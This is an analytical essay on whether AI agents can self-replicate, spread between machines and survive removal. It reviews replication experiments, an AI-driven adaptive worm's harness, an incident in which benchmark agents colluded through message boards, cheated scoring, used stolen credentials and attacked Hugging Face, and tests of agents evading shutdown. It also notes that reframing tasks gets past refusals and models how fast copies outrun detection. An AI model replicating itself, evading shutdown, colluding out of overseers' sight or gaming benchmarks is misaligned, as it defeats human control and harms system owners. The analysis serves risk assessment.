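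Other models had trouble at other stages. The next table shows the share of non-refusing runs that reached each point, followed by the same calculation with three tries per stage.

| Model | Took control | Copied the weights | Made a working copy | With three tries per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% | 13% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% | 84% |
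| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 16% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 81% | over 99% |

Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest model in the table, started the second agent in 27 of 28 runs, and all 27 copied the weights. Eleven of those runs failed at the next stage because the model didn't start on the new machine. Qwen3.6-27B's handoffs went much better than those of the 122-billion-parameter model, which used a different harness. The harness alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Qwen3.6-35B used the same harness as Qwen3.6-27B and still failed at the handoff in 15 of 25 runs.

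Anthropic's models copied Qwen's weights instead of their own, and a single agent did all the work, so there was no handoff. Opus 4.5 took control of the target in all 37 runs and started the model in 26, but only six copies responded. Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 29 of 36 runs, and five of its seven failures came at the same final stage, getting the started model to respond.

Each model was weak at one or two stages and fairly reliable at the rest, and the weak stages differed from model to model. If only the length of a stage mattered, every model should have struggled most at the stage that takes a person longest. GPT-5.2 and other models also got stuck in different places on the Checkers Jumping puzzle.

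### How well task horizon predicts the results

Newer models replicated more often, which gives some support to the argument that task horizon limits replication. Opus 4, from May 2025, made a working copy in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16%, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to 33% with GPT-5.4. Task horizons also grew quickly over the same months.

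The actual success rates fit much less well. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. On METR's curve, with the slope assumed earlier (an 80% horizon one fifth as long as the 50% horizon), it would succeed 81% of the time at a task that takes a person about two and a quarter hours. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so it should have made a working copy in about half of its runs, but it made none in 47 runs.

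Uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon can't explain GPT-5's 47 straight failures. If the horizon were 66 hours, the top of the estimated interval, the task would take a person about 12 hours. GPT-5 should then have succeeded 19% of the time, and the chance of 47 straight failures would be about one in 20,000. Something specific probably blocked GPT-5. Air and colleagues found that models generally took over the target at high rates but differed far more in whether they could then replicate, so GPT-5 probably got stuck somewhere in the copying.

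An older result also suggests that the copying stages don't need a long horizon. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which Qwen2.5-32B, a much weaker model than any of theirs, replicated in 70% of runs. It had a simple harness and direct access to the target, so it didn't have to break in. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B replicated in only 30% of the runs in which it had already taken control. Palisade's general-purpose harness, which wasn't adjusted for the task, may explain part of the gap.

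### Why 84% is an upper bound

Applying the retry formula to each stage, with a separate success rate for each, raises Qwen3.5-122B's calculated chance of completing the whole chain from 19% to 84%. Retrying only the handoff would raise it to just 34%, because many of the model's runs also failed at other stages.

The calculation assumes that tries are independent, which the data can't confirm. Air and colleagues used 22 versions of the instructions, which varied in how they presented the task and how much they told the second agent. If half of these versions always led the first agent to start a second one and the other half never did, the handoff would still succeed 50% of the time on average. But retrying with the same instructions wouldn't help, and the whole chain would succeed 48% of the time. If every stage were like this, the chain's success rate would stay at 19% even with retries.

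The agent would also have to detect each failure. The first agent launched the second in the background, so it could have finished its own part without detecting that the copying had failed. A harness could easily check whether a second agent is running, and start another if it isn't. Palisade's targets also had no owner who might notice repeated login attempts.

An agent that learned from its failed tries could succeed more often than the formula predicts, because the formula treats every try as equally likely to succeed. But the agent would have to diagnose what went wrong, and in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues reviewed, agents rarely acted on evidence that they were mistaken.

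Air and colleagues write that failures after the second agent had started typically happened because a context filled up or a transfer ran out of time, and they distinguish these causes from limits on capability. This seems right for the transfers, since a longer time limit would solve the problem without the agent needing any new skill. It is less clear for full contexts. An agent fills its context by working for a long time without finishing, so this may be a form of the task-horizon problem, though one that a fresh start can help with.

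### Copies that make further copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could attack another machine. They saved the state in which an agent had left its copy and started new runs from there. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

The copies weren't necessarily less able than the original. They ran the same weights, and they took control of the second and third targets in 94% and 96% of runs, compared with 64% for the original on the first target. The targets had different weaknesses, and those on the later ones may have been easier for the model to find. Success also required more in these runs, because the new copy had to launch an agent against the next machine as well as respond to requests. The handoff still often failed, and a second agent started in only 29 of the 90 runs that gained control of the third target.

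These percentages exclude refusals, but a refusal can stop a chain just as an error can. On the third target, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 327 of 421 runs, often calling the task unauthorised access. Counting refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 6% to 1.4%. In the earlier example of a copy that makes 24 attempts a day and lasts one day, the reproduction number would fall from about 1.44 to 0.34, and the population would die out.

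Refusals are a weak protection. None of the 114 runs on the second target ended in one, and describing the work as a security competition or a safety test could get around refusals. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to comply.

In the most complete demonstration, Air and colleagues removed the saved states and used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine and did not intervene again. The model copied itself to the second machine, that copy copied itself to the third, and the third copied itself to the fourth. The whole chain took 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

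One completed chain shows that an open-weight model can complete one, but not how often it would. At the 33% success rate that Qwen3.6-27B had on the first target, one chain in 27 would get through three machines without a failure. If three tries per stage raised the success rate for each stage to the optimistic 86%, nearly two in three chains would get through all three.

The targets were weak and named in advance. They also had no firewall, limit on repeated attempts or intrusion detection, and each stored login details for the underlying machine where real applications rarely keep them. The rates for the first four stages are therefore weak evidence about real servers. The later rates are better evidence, because installing a large model on a machine the agent already controls is much the same job in a laboratory as outside one, as long as nobody interferes. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had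 criticised the soft targets, still thought this was probably the first time an AI model had shown it could break into a new server and copy itself there, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

### Small models on home devices

The clearest sign that models have trouble joining stages comes from an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). Zhou and Freeman asked whether small models could spread across cheap household electronics. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out from beginning to end.

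Their experiments covered different parts of the problem:

- Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. It managed this on eight of nine types, which ranged from small hobbyist boards to data-centre processors.
- The researchers split Gemma 4 26B, a model too large for any one device, across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or roughly a word every three or four seconds.
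- An agent had to spread through a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. On each machine, it had to gain access, transfer the files, start a model and continue to the next.

GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that completed the third experiment on its own. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports. But the imitation devices couldn't hold GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. It ran on a separate server throughout and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the devices.

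GLM-5.2 showed that it could direct the whole chain, but it did not replicate itself by the strict definition. The only models that could finish the chain were too large to fit on the devices.

Small models' failure on the full sequence doesn't by itself prove that joining steps is especially hard. Anthropic's account of replication has five steps, according to volny.centrum.cz, and a model that succeeded at each step 80% of the time would complete all five only 33% of the time. In five trials, the number GLM-5.2 had, such a model would have about a one in seven chance of never completing the sequence. Bad luck could therefore explain one model's failure, but it is a poor explanation for the failure of every open-weight model.

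If accumulating errors were the only problem, three tries per step would raise the 33% to 96%. But retries might help these models less than that. The researchers had given them a way to ask a larger model for help, and Tom's Hardware reports that the models couldn't use it in any meaningful way. A model that can't tell when it needs help, or can't explain what has gone wrong, may also be bad at deciding which step to repeat. Small models could do many of the steps, but no open-weight model other than GLM-5.2 completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it, so the missing ability may have been directing the work.

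The test was also easier than a real attack. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, and Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had set them up to succeed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections.

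Kurtzer is right that no model copied itself onto the devices and that the open connections left little to hack. His criticism about agency is harder to accept, because the agent had to carry out a sequence that other models failed to complete in the same conditions, so the setup did not guarantee success.

Zhou and Freeman give a rough estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports this as meaning that small models could then replicate autonomously. The forecast uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability, so it depends on the assumption that a small model with GLM-5.2's general ability could also link the stages of replication as well as GLM-5.2 does. GPT-5's result in the Palisade experiment is a reason for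 caution, because it never finished the chain despite its overall ability. Palisade's results for smaller models give the forecast some support, since Qwen3.6-35B made working copies in 13% of runs and its predecessor of the same size made none.

Even if a small model could finish the sequence, retries would be slow on such weak hardware. At its initial 45% success rate, Qwen3.5-9B would need two and a half to five days on average to get a model running on the TV boxes, assuming each failed try took as long as a successful one. (For Gemma 4 26B, Anthropic estimated 71 to 150 hours for a single successful try.) With inherited notes, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate reached 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. That would cut the average to between 33 and 61 hours for this stage alone, compared with under an hour for a complete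 copy in Palisade's chain of rented machines.

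## Whether tools and shared records can supply continuity that a model lacks

The small models in Zhou and Freeman's study could do many of the steps of replication but couldn't direct the sequence. Continuity in a long project requires a record of what has been done, learned and found to fail, and a way of deciding what comes next. A long-running agent keeps most of this in its own context, but software, shared notes or other agents could supply it instead.

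In one case from 2026, researchers designed a harness that supplied continuity for a small model. In another that year, agents built a system of shared notes without being asked.

### A worm that plans for each machine

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that makes a separate plan for each machine it reaches. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop it by patching the weaknesses it relies on. This worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre processor, and the researchers did not retrain the model.

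Models of this size easily lose track of a task. They repeat an approach that has already failed, or attempt a later stage before finishing an earlier one. They find login details but no longer have them in context when they need them. They also mix up their connections to different machines.

The harness works around these faults by dividing the attack on each machine into eight phases, from finding machines on the network to starting a copy. Each phase gives the model one objective and only the tools for it. Before the next phase begins, ordinary code checks that the agent has met the objective, so the model can't continue on the false assumption that it already controls the machine. Each phase also has a step limit. When the agent reaches it, it moves on or, in the most important phases, leaves that machine and picks another.

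Each step takes several calls to the model. The first call proposes a plan, and the second compares the plan with the record of past commands and removes whatever has already failed. The third chooses an action. The fourth summarises the result and adds any new facts to a permanent list, and the fifth judges whether the agent is making progress. After several negative judgements in a row, the harness makes the agent drop its theory about the machine's weakness and try a different one. Guan and colleagues added this rule because the model otherwise kept pursuing hopeless approaches.

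The stored findings have three levels, covering the whole mission, the current machine and the current theory. Each model call receives only the parts it needs. Login details found early therefore remain available dozens of steps later, after the original text has dropped out of the model's context.

The copies also work from shared records. A copy reserves a machine before attacking it, so two copies don't attack the same one. A new copy receives a list of the remaining targets, and login details found by one copy go into a store that all copies can read. When one copy gives up on a machine, another can try it later with a fresh line of reasoning.

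### How far the worm spread

Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, each time starting from a single agent and leaving it alone for seven days. On average, it correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, took over 23.1 and started copies on 20.4. The chain of copies averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in two runs.

Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, so single attempts were much less reliable than these totals suggest. If every success was on a different machine, the copies made about 52 attempts per run, or fewer than two per machine.

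The published rates suggest that retries added roughly five machines to the total taken over. The 44% success rate gives extra weight to difficult machines, because copies kept going back to them. When every machine counts equally, the rate was 52% for known software flaws and 55% for more general weaknesses such as bad configuration. With one attempt at each of the 33 machines, copies would therefore have taken control of about 18. About ten machines had still not been taken over after a week, as one would expect if failures on the same machine tend to repeat, which is the main weakness of the retry formula.

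But these retries also had an advantage that the formula leaves out, because a later copy could know something the first one did not. Some machines were vulnerable only to an agent with login details from elsewhere on the network, so an attempt that could not succeed on the first day might work on the fourth.

Once the worm controlled a machine, it started a copy there 88% of the time. When left to do this itself, the model had kept making syntax errors while installing the software, so the researchers wrote tools that pack, install and launch the copy, and left the model to handle any problems. In Palisade's experiment, which used a general-purpose harness, half of one model's remaining runs failed when it had to start a second agent.

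Most of these copies did not include the weights. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have a processor that could run the model, and copies on the others sent their requests to a model elsewhere. To save hardware, the researchers handled all the requests on a pool of their own processors, so the main runs didn't test whether the worm could install its model on a new machine. In a separate test, the worm did so in 22 of 32 attempts. The figure of 20.4 is best read as a count of working agents, most of which would depend on a few machines with powerful processors.

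The number of worm copies grew roughly linearly at first and then levelled off, with one new copy about every eight hours across the whole network. If each copy makes new ones at a steady rate, growth should speed up as copies accumulate. A network of 33 machines may be too small to show that acceleration, because the easy targets soon run out.

### What the designers contributed

The failures suggest that the harness kept the model on track. In 66% of failed takeovers, the agent had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable method, but its commands didn't work. In another 25%, it had identified the right kind of weakness but couldn't locate it on the machine. Guan and colleagues conclude that precision, which improves with model size, limited the model more than strategy did.

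It is harder to say which parts of the harness mattered. The researchers report that a model in a simple loop fails quickly at this work, but all 15 runs used the full harness. METR found that general-purpose harnesses did little for much stronger models, but the worm's harness was built for one job and its model needed more help.

The people who built it had also done most of the long-range thinking before the first run started. They decided what the phases were, how to check each one and when to give up, and they placed the boundaries between phases after seeing where the model went wrong. They also gave the model a library of guidance and a searchable collection of documents on published weaknesses. With these, it took over machines in 41 of 67 attempts that involved weaknesses made public only after its training. The agents didn't have to come up with the design, though it wasn't completely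 fixed, because they sometimes rewrote their own code after a failure without being told to.

The network was also favourable to the worm. Every machine had at least one weakness the worm could in principle use, whereas a real network would mix vulnerable machines with secure ones. No software blocked the attacks, and nobody looked for the copies or removed them. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would help the worm hide or survive removal. The runs are good evidence that a harness can keep a small model working on one project for a week, provided the project goes as the harness's designers expected.

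### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found traces of other agents in a shared service for installing software and began to leave messages there. The exchange grew into a joint attack on Hugging Face to find out how the benchmark was scored.

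*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

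This was not self-replication, because OpenAI's researchers launched the agents, including the later ones, and supplied the computing power. The agents passed on information and tools. The incident is relevant because a project continued as agents joined and left.

Many of the agents ran for several days. The first started late on 7 July, and a large share stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, so an agent in that group ran for a little over four days at most. Agents used message boards for much longer, about ten weeks with interruptions. OpenAI's technical report traces the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked whether anyone had a file it needed, and agents used one board or another until OpenAI shut them down on 20 July. The 70,000 messages come from only five days of that period. The July agents had not been running in May, so anything that connected the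 two periods had to pass through something other than an agent's own memory.

### What carried over between agents

The clearest handover took place on 9 July. The agent that founded the main board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget introduced itself and asked for the founder's notes. The founder posted a file of findings and unfinished projects. After reading that the founder had already inspected one component, the new agent decided not to check it again.

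The successor then coordinated hundreds of agents for more than two days. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it.

These notes could be very short. Agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context to make sense. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because most of the agents were instances of the same model working on similar tasks. A model writing to a copy of itself can leave out whatever both would assume, which would also help a replicating agent brief its successor. But the note still has to include facts particular to the job, such as the student's university in the 2023 test.

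The board also made up for lost memory. Technical resets occasionally returned an agent to an earlier state, and it lost its recent work. Messages on the board survived these resets, and agents seem to have begun backing up their notes there. One agent found messages it had sent but did not remember.

Responsibilities could also pass from one agent to another. In one case, the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because the team had agreed that only one agent should make changes. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The first agent later returned, but neither agent had to stay active throughout, because the rules and the precedent were on the board.

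Some joint work was beyond any single agent, however long it ran. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never see how that answer was scored. Agents got around this by setting up automatic reports that would reach the others after their own runs ended. Several took part even though it put their own tasks at risk. Wijk and colleagues think that even very long-lived agents of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the board's milestones alone, but say this is hard to judge without further experiments.

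OpenAI wiped the agents' message board on 6 July, when it rebuilt the shared service that agent activity had overloaded. It did not realise how important the board was. The evaluations restarted the next day, and within about a day agents were leaving messages again. The old messages were gone, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the main model had gone through training in May and June, when earlier boards existed. OpenAI found that training had reinforced unauthorised communication between agents, and believes this probably made them think of using a board more readily.

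A model's weights can also supply continuity, because an agent that starts with an empty context can still have habits that training reinforced when earlier agents succeeded. Adding habits this way would be difficult for copies on machines outside a company, because it takes a training run. Those copies would keep the habits the model had when it was copied and then rely on written records.

In the last example, on 19 July, agents running on another internal OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. The two groups didn't need to run at the same time for the later agents to continue the earlier ones' work.

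### Where the shared record failed

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could work out the correct answer to any of their tasks by cheating. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. They spent days, and most of their joint effort, looking for ways to get past this check. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't have one, so submitting the answers would have been enough. According to OpenAI, the extra work did not improve their scores.

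The board helped this mistake persist. The founder passed the belief to its successor, and new agents picked it up along with everything useful. The agents corrected other errors quickly. When resets began, for example, one theory was that agents were running out of memory, but it lost support as more resets occurred and agents reported cases that didn't fit. The difference is probably that resets kept providing evidence, while an agent that tested the scorer by submitting its answer would be gone before the result came back. Replicating copies that shared notes on how to hide would have the same difficulty correcting a mistake if investigators were watching them silently.

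Coordination was uneven too. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and took the silence as permission. Many also drifted from their original purpose. One agent reasoned that its task had been an exploit challenge and that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Others gave up what chance they had of completing their own task because a coordinator asked them to. If coherent agency means keeping to one goal, the group was more coherent than many of its members, although its goal was partly based on a mistake.

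The simultaneous stop on 12 July was an unplanned test of how much the project depended on particular agents. The agents that stopped included all eleven that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply. On 13 July, some of the remaining agents returned to the shared service under a new coordinator and gained administrator access to it. The records were good enough for others to continue part of the work. We can't tell how much of the decline was due to losing the coordinators, because so many other agents stopped with them.

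### How reliable the account is

The basic counts are reliable. Wijk and colleagues traced 99 of 100 random messages from the board to an agent in their set of about 1,300 transcripts. Their judgements about how well the agents cooperated are less reliable. The team had six days at OpenAI's offices and far more text than people could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that it may have overstated how well the agents coordinated.

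OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes criticism of the short time on site and of the decision to leave out the agents' earlier attempts to break out of their test environment. The omission matters for continuity because the evidence for what lasted from May to July comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own report.

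The incident also can't show what weak agents would do. An internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 95% of the agents, and OpenAI had trained it to persist and work with other agents. Only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched participated, and agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

### Designed and self-organised continuity

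In both cases, a project went on for days without any one agent keeping track of all of it, though the cases differ in almost every other way.

| | Adaptive worm | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Small open-weight model | Mostly a leading research model |
| Who divided up the work | Researchers, in advance | Agents, as they went along |
| Where the records were | Stored findings that the harness managed | A message board that agents managed |
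| What caught mistakes | Automatic checks between phases | Other agents, when they saw contrary evidence |
| What happened after a failure | The harness sent the agent elsewhere, and another copy could try | Another agent might take over |
| Where new agents came from | The worm made copies | OpenAI launched them |
| How long the work lasted | Seven days, by design | Five days on the main board |

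This counts against the simplest form of the horizon argument, because a project that takes a week does not need an agent that can stay coherent for a week. The horizon measured for one agent working alone may also be shorter than that of a group that keeps good records. But both cases still relied on long-range judgement. People exercised it beforehand for the worm, while in the incident it came from coordinating agents that ran for days and were among the most capable in existence.

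The source of that judgement affects how well each system handles change. The worm can switch to another attack, machine or copy because its designers provided for all three. If a change made the eight phases the wrong plan, the small model would have to redesign its own harness, but it could not be relied on even to abandon a failing attack unless forced to. The agents in the incident were more adaptable. They found new ways to communicate after losing the old ones, and moved between projects as opportunities came up. But their system had nothing like the worm's automatic checks, and they continued to treat a nonexistent scorer as real.

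Nobody has shown that a weak model can organise its own continuity, and the limited evidence suggests it can't. Zhou and Freeman's small models couldn't make good use of a larger model's help, and using a message board would be harder. They would have to identify what to record, judge which of the other agents' claims were reliable, and drop their own plan when another agent had a better one.

A strong model could, however, write a harness for weak copies, as Guan and colleagues did for theirs. Agents on the board already wrote tools with instructions that other agents could follow, and about 7% of the transcripts show agents using one family of these tools. Those users were mostly as capable as the agents that wrote the tools. Writing a complete harness that keeps a much weaker model on course would be a bigger step, and there doesn't seem to be a published test of whether a model can do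 it. If one can, a single capable founder could supply the plan, and its copies would need a long task horizon only when the plan stopped working.

Copies of a stronger model would not need such a founder. OpenAI expects open-source models to be about as capable as the models in the incident soon. Copies of such a model could organise themselves if they could find machines large enough to run it and somewhere to keep a common record. The worm had easy access to such a place on the network it was attacking, as did the agents on a service that OpenAI ran for them. Copies scattered across rented or stolen machines would have to set one up and keep it running themselves.

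## Whether copies last when someone is trying to remove them

Nobody tried to remove the worm's copies during their week on the test network. The best evidence on whether agents could withstand people trying to stop them comes from METR's investigation inside four AI companies, reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR judged that between 16 February and 16 March, agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't protect it from a determined search or shutdown.

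### Why METR expected the agents to fail

A short horizon on ordinary software work doesn't explain the verdict. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) says that the best of the companies' internal models completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours.

Part of the explanation is that spreading between machines and avoiding shutdown for weeks would take long, coherent work. An agent would have to complete a long series of steps without one fatal mistake. It would need to keep its access working, set up backups, and stay in contact with them without leaving suspicious traces. If anyone investigated, all the records it had left would have to be consistent with each other.

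The rest concerns judgement, which a longer horizon might not improve. METR saw agents try to hide things in ways that made them stand out more, and give incoherent justifications. A METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model. He collected 32 strategies for avoiding the company's oversight, half of them effective and half not, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. With only 32 items, a model that was right 60% of the time would often score like one that was guessing. Still, judging someone else's plan is a short task, and an agent that chooses a bad plan will fail however long it can keep working.

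METR also found that agents were much weaker where "hill-climbing" was difficult or risky. Hill-climbing means making many small attempts, getting quick feedback on each, and building on whatever works. Retries depend on the same conditions, so the agents were strongest at the kind of work the retry argument describes and weakest at hiding, where one failed attempt can reveal the whole operation.

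Rein expected Anthropic to catch a misbehaving model within days, or weeks at most, because the model would need to take many actions to achieve anything important. Staff could then undo most of what it had done. He also thought the model could gain only a small foothold, with enough computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model.

These findings don't transfer directly to copies on outside machines. Defenders have less control over those machines, but a copy there has to find and keep computing power, which an agent inside a company already has. METR stands by its conclusions, but the companies had some influence over what it published. They could withdraw from the exercise without explanation and redact non-public information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central.

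### A shutdown process that doesn't learn

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested agents against repeated removal, though not removal by people. The work grew out of an earlier question about whether agents would copy themselves without being told to.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by four of the laboratory's researchers, tested agents that had to keep a language-model service running smoothly as demand changed. The agents worked on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run services under shared management software, and could start more copies of themselves to handle the load. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure.

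The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds that larger models replicated more readily than smaller ones from the same family, while models that reasoned explicitly tended to be more restrained. A shortage of resources stopped some models from replicating, but a threat of shutdown could make them start again, even when their instructions prohibited replication. These results concern when agents choose to make copies and provide little evidence about how long the copies would last.

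The newer experiment is closer to a test of persistence. The agent ran as a service on the cluster, with instructions to keep that service continuously available, while an automatic process kept reducing the number of running copies. The agent could add copies to its existing deployment (the group of copies that the cluster manages together), but the process would keep removing them. To succeed, the agent had to create a separate deployment that the process didn't target.

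The laboratory tested 21 models and model settings. On average, they started at least one new copy in 62% of runs but set up a separate deployment in only 12%. Seven of the 21 set up a separate deployment at least once. The individual rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests ten runs each, so a score of zero is consistent with a true success rate as high as one in four. The table shows some of the results.

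| Model | Started a new copy | Set up a separate deployment | Went beyond three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Most of these models could copy themselves but didn't change their method when it stopped working. In one run, Qwen2.5-72B raised the number of copies, and when the number fell, it raised it again without trying anything else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the opposite mistake in one run. It had already set up a separate deployment, but then it checked the original, which was still shrinking, and created another deployment that it didn't need.

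Neither mistake looks like a failure of task horizon. Creating the separate deployment took a single command, and a person who knew the software would need only minutes to see why adding copies to the old one was useless. The agents failed to make very small adaptations. Retries wouldn't have helped Qwen2.5-72B, because it was already retrying, and a fresh copy with the same weights might well have done the same.

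The tested models date from 2024 to mid-2025, when the best public models had task horizons of an hour or two, so current models would probably do much better. But even a perfect score would be little evidence that an agent could survive a real opponent, because the process followed the same rule throughout and never looked for the new deployment. A human administrator could have found it in the cluster's list of deployments, deleted it and withdrawn the agent's permission to create more. The agents also never had to find another machine, because the new deployment was on the same cluster.

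### Rent, identity and income

Even if no one is trying to remove them, copies can disappear if they can't pay for their machines. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting suitable hardware at $1 to $2 an hour for the smaller models in their experiment, which need one data-centre processor, and $5 to $8 an hour for the largest, which needs two of a more powerful kind. Over 30 days, a copy would cost $720 to $1,440 for a smaller model and $3,600 to $5,760 for the largest.

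Replicating uses up a fixed sum of money faster. At these prices, $5,000 would run one small copy for 2,500 to 5,000 hours, or about three and a half to seven months. Ten copies sharing the same money would last 10 to 21 days. To grow on rented machines, copies need income. To pay its own rent and a successor's first month, a copy would have to earn between $1,440 and $2,880 a month.

AI agents have done poorly in the available tests of earning money. In one test from the first half of 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access, and told to make as much money as possible. 80,000 Hours reports that it made nothing in any of its four runs. Four failures could still occur with a true success rate as high as about one in two, and four days is too short for many honest businesses to make a profit. The result still suggests that agents find it harder to earn money to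 rent computers than to install a model, which Opus 4.6 and its contemporaries could often do within an hour.

Agents running real businesses have more time, but also more chances to make mistakes. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Scheduling mistakes also forced the shop to close for three days. In 2025, METR cited agents' similar trouble with stocking a vending machine as a reason for its doubts.

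A copy that falls three days behind on its rent may lose its machine and everything stored there, whereas a shop that closes for three days can reopen. This makes steady income a better test of coherent agency than total profit. An agent whose total income would cover a year's rent could still fail if one bad week left it unable to pay. Savings reduce that risk, but building them takes foresight, as any reserve does.

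Some parts of upkeep are short tasks. In one METR example, Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular AI model through an account that had no credit left. It searched online, found someone offering a different model for free, and used that. An agent that called its model over the internet might replace a lost provider in a similar way, as long as the substitute was capable enough.

Identity checks are harder to get past by trying repeatedly, because an agent that tries again still has no passport. Models failed every identity check in RepliBench in 2025. In the Hugging Face incident, agents avoided such checks by using other people's accounts. OpenAI found some of the login details among the agents' files on 20 July and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Someone else's account can get an agent past a check it would fail, but only until the owner or the provider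 notices.

Copies that break into machines don't need an identity or money for rent. Their survival depends on how long they can stay on a machine before its owner finds and removes them.

### How quickly defenders find intruders

Palisade's agents could make a copy within an hour, much less time than it usually takes to detect an intruder. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the security firm's investigations of break-ins during 2025, reports a median detection time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The ten-day median that Air and colleagues cited is therefore out of date. Mandiant explains that some intruders now stay hidden for longer, often on equipment that security software doesn't cover.

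A copy that lasted 14 days could make 336 one-hour attempts and would replace itself if one of them succeeded. At a 6% success rate, it could spend 20 hours on each attempt and still replace itself on average. So if defenders are as slow as they were with the intruders Mandiant studied, copying is much faster than it needs to be.

But defenders don't need to wait for the median copy. They need to find only one to learn that the population exists, and the more copies there are, the sooner that happens. Suppose that owners find each copy independently, at a constant rate that gives a median of 14 days. The average number of new copies that a population makes before anyone finds one of them is then equal to its reproduction number. (Every event is either a new copy or a discovery, and the odds between them are the same however many copies there are.)

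The table shows this number for three of Palisade's success rates. In the last column, the agent also spends a day finding each target.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | New copies before the first discovery, one-hour attempts | The same, with a day's search before each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 29 | 1 |
| 33% | 160 | 6 |
| 81% | 393 | 16 |

If each attempt takes an hour and 6% succeed, the first discovery of a copy would typically come a little over two days after the first copy started, even though the median time to discover any single copy is 14 days. If each attempt also requires a day's search beforehand, the first discovery would come after about 11 days, when there might be only two copies to remove.

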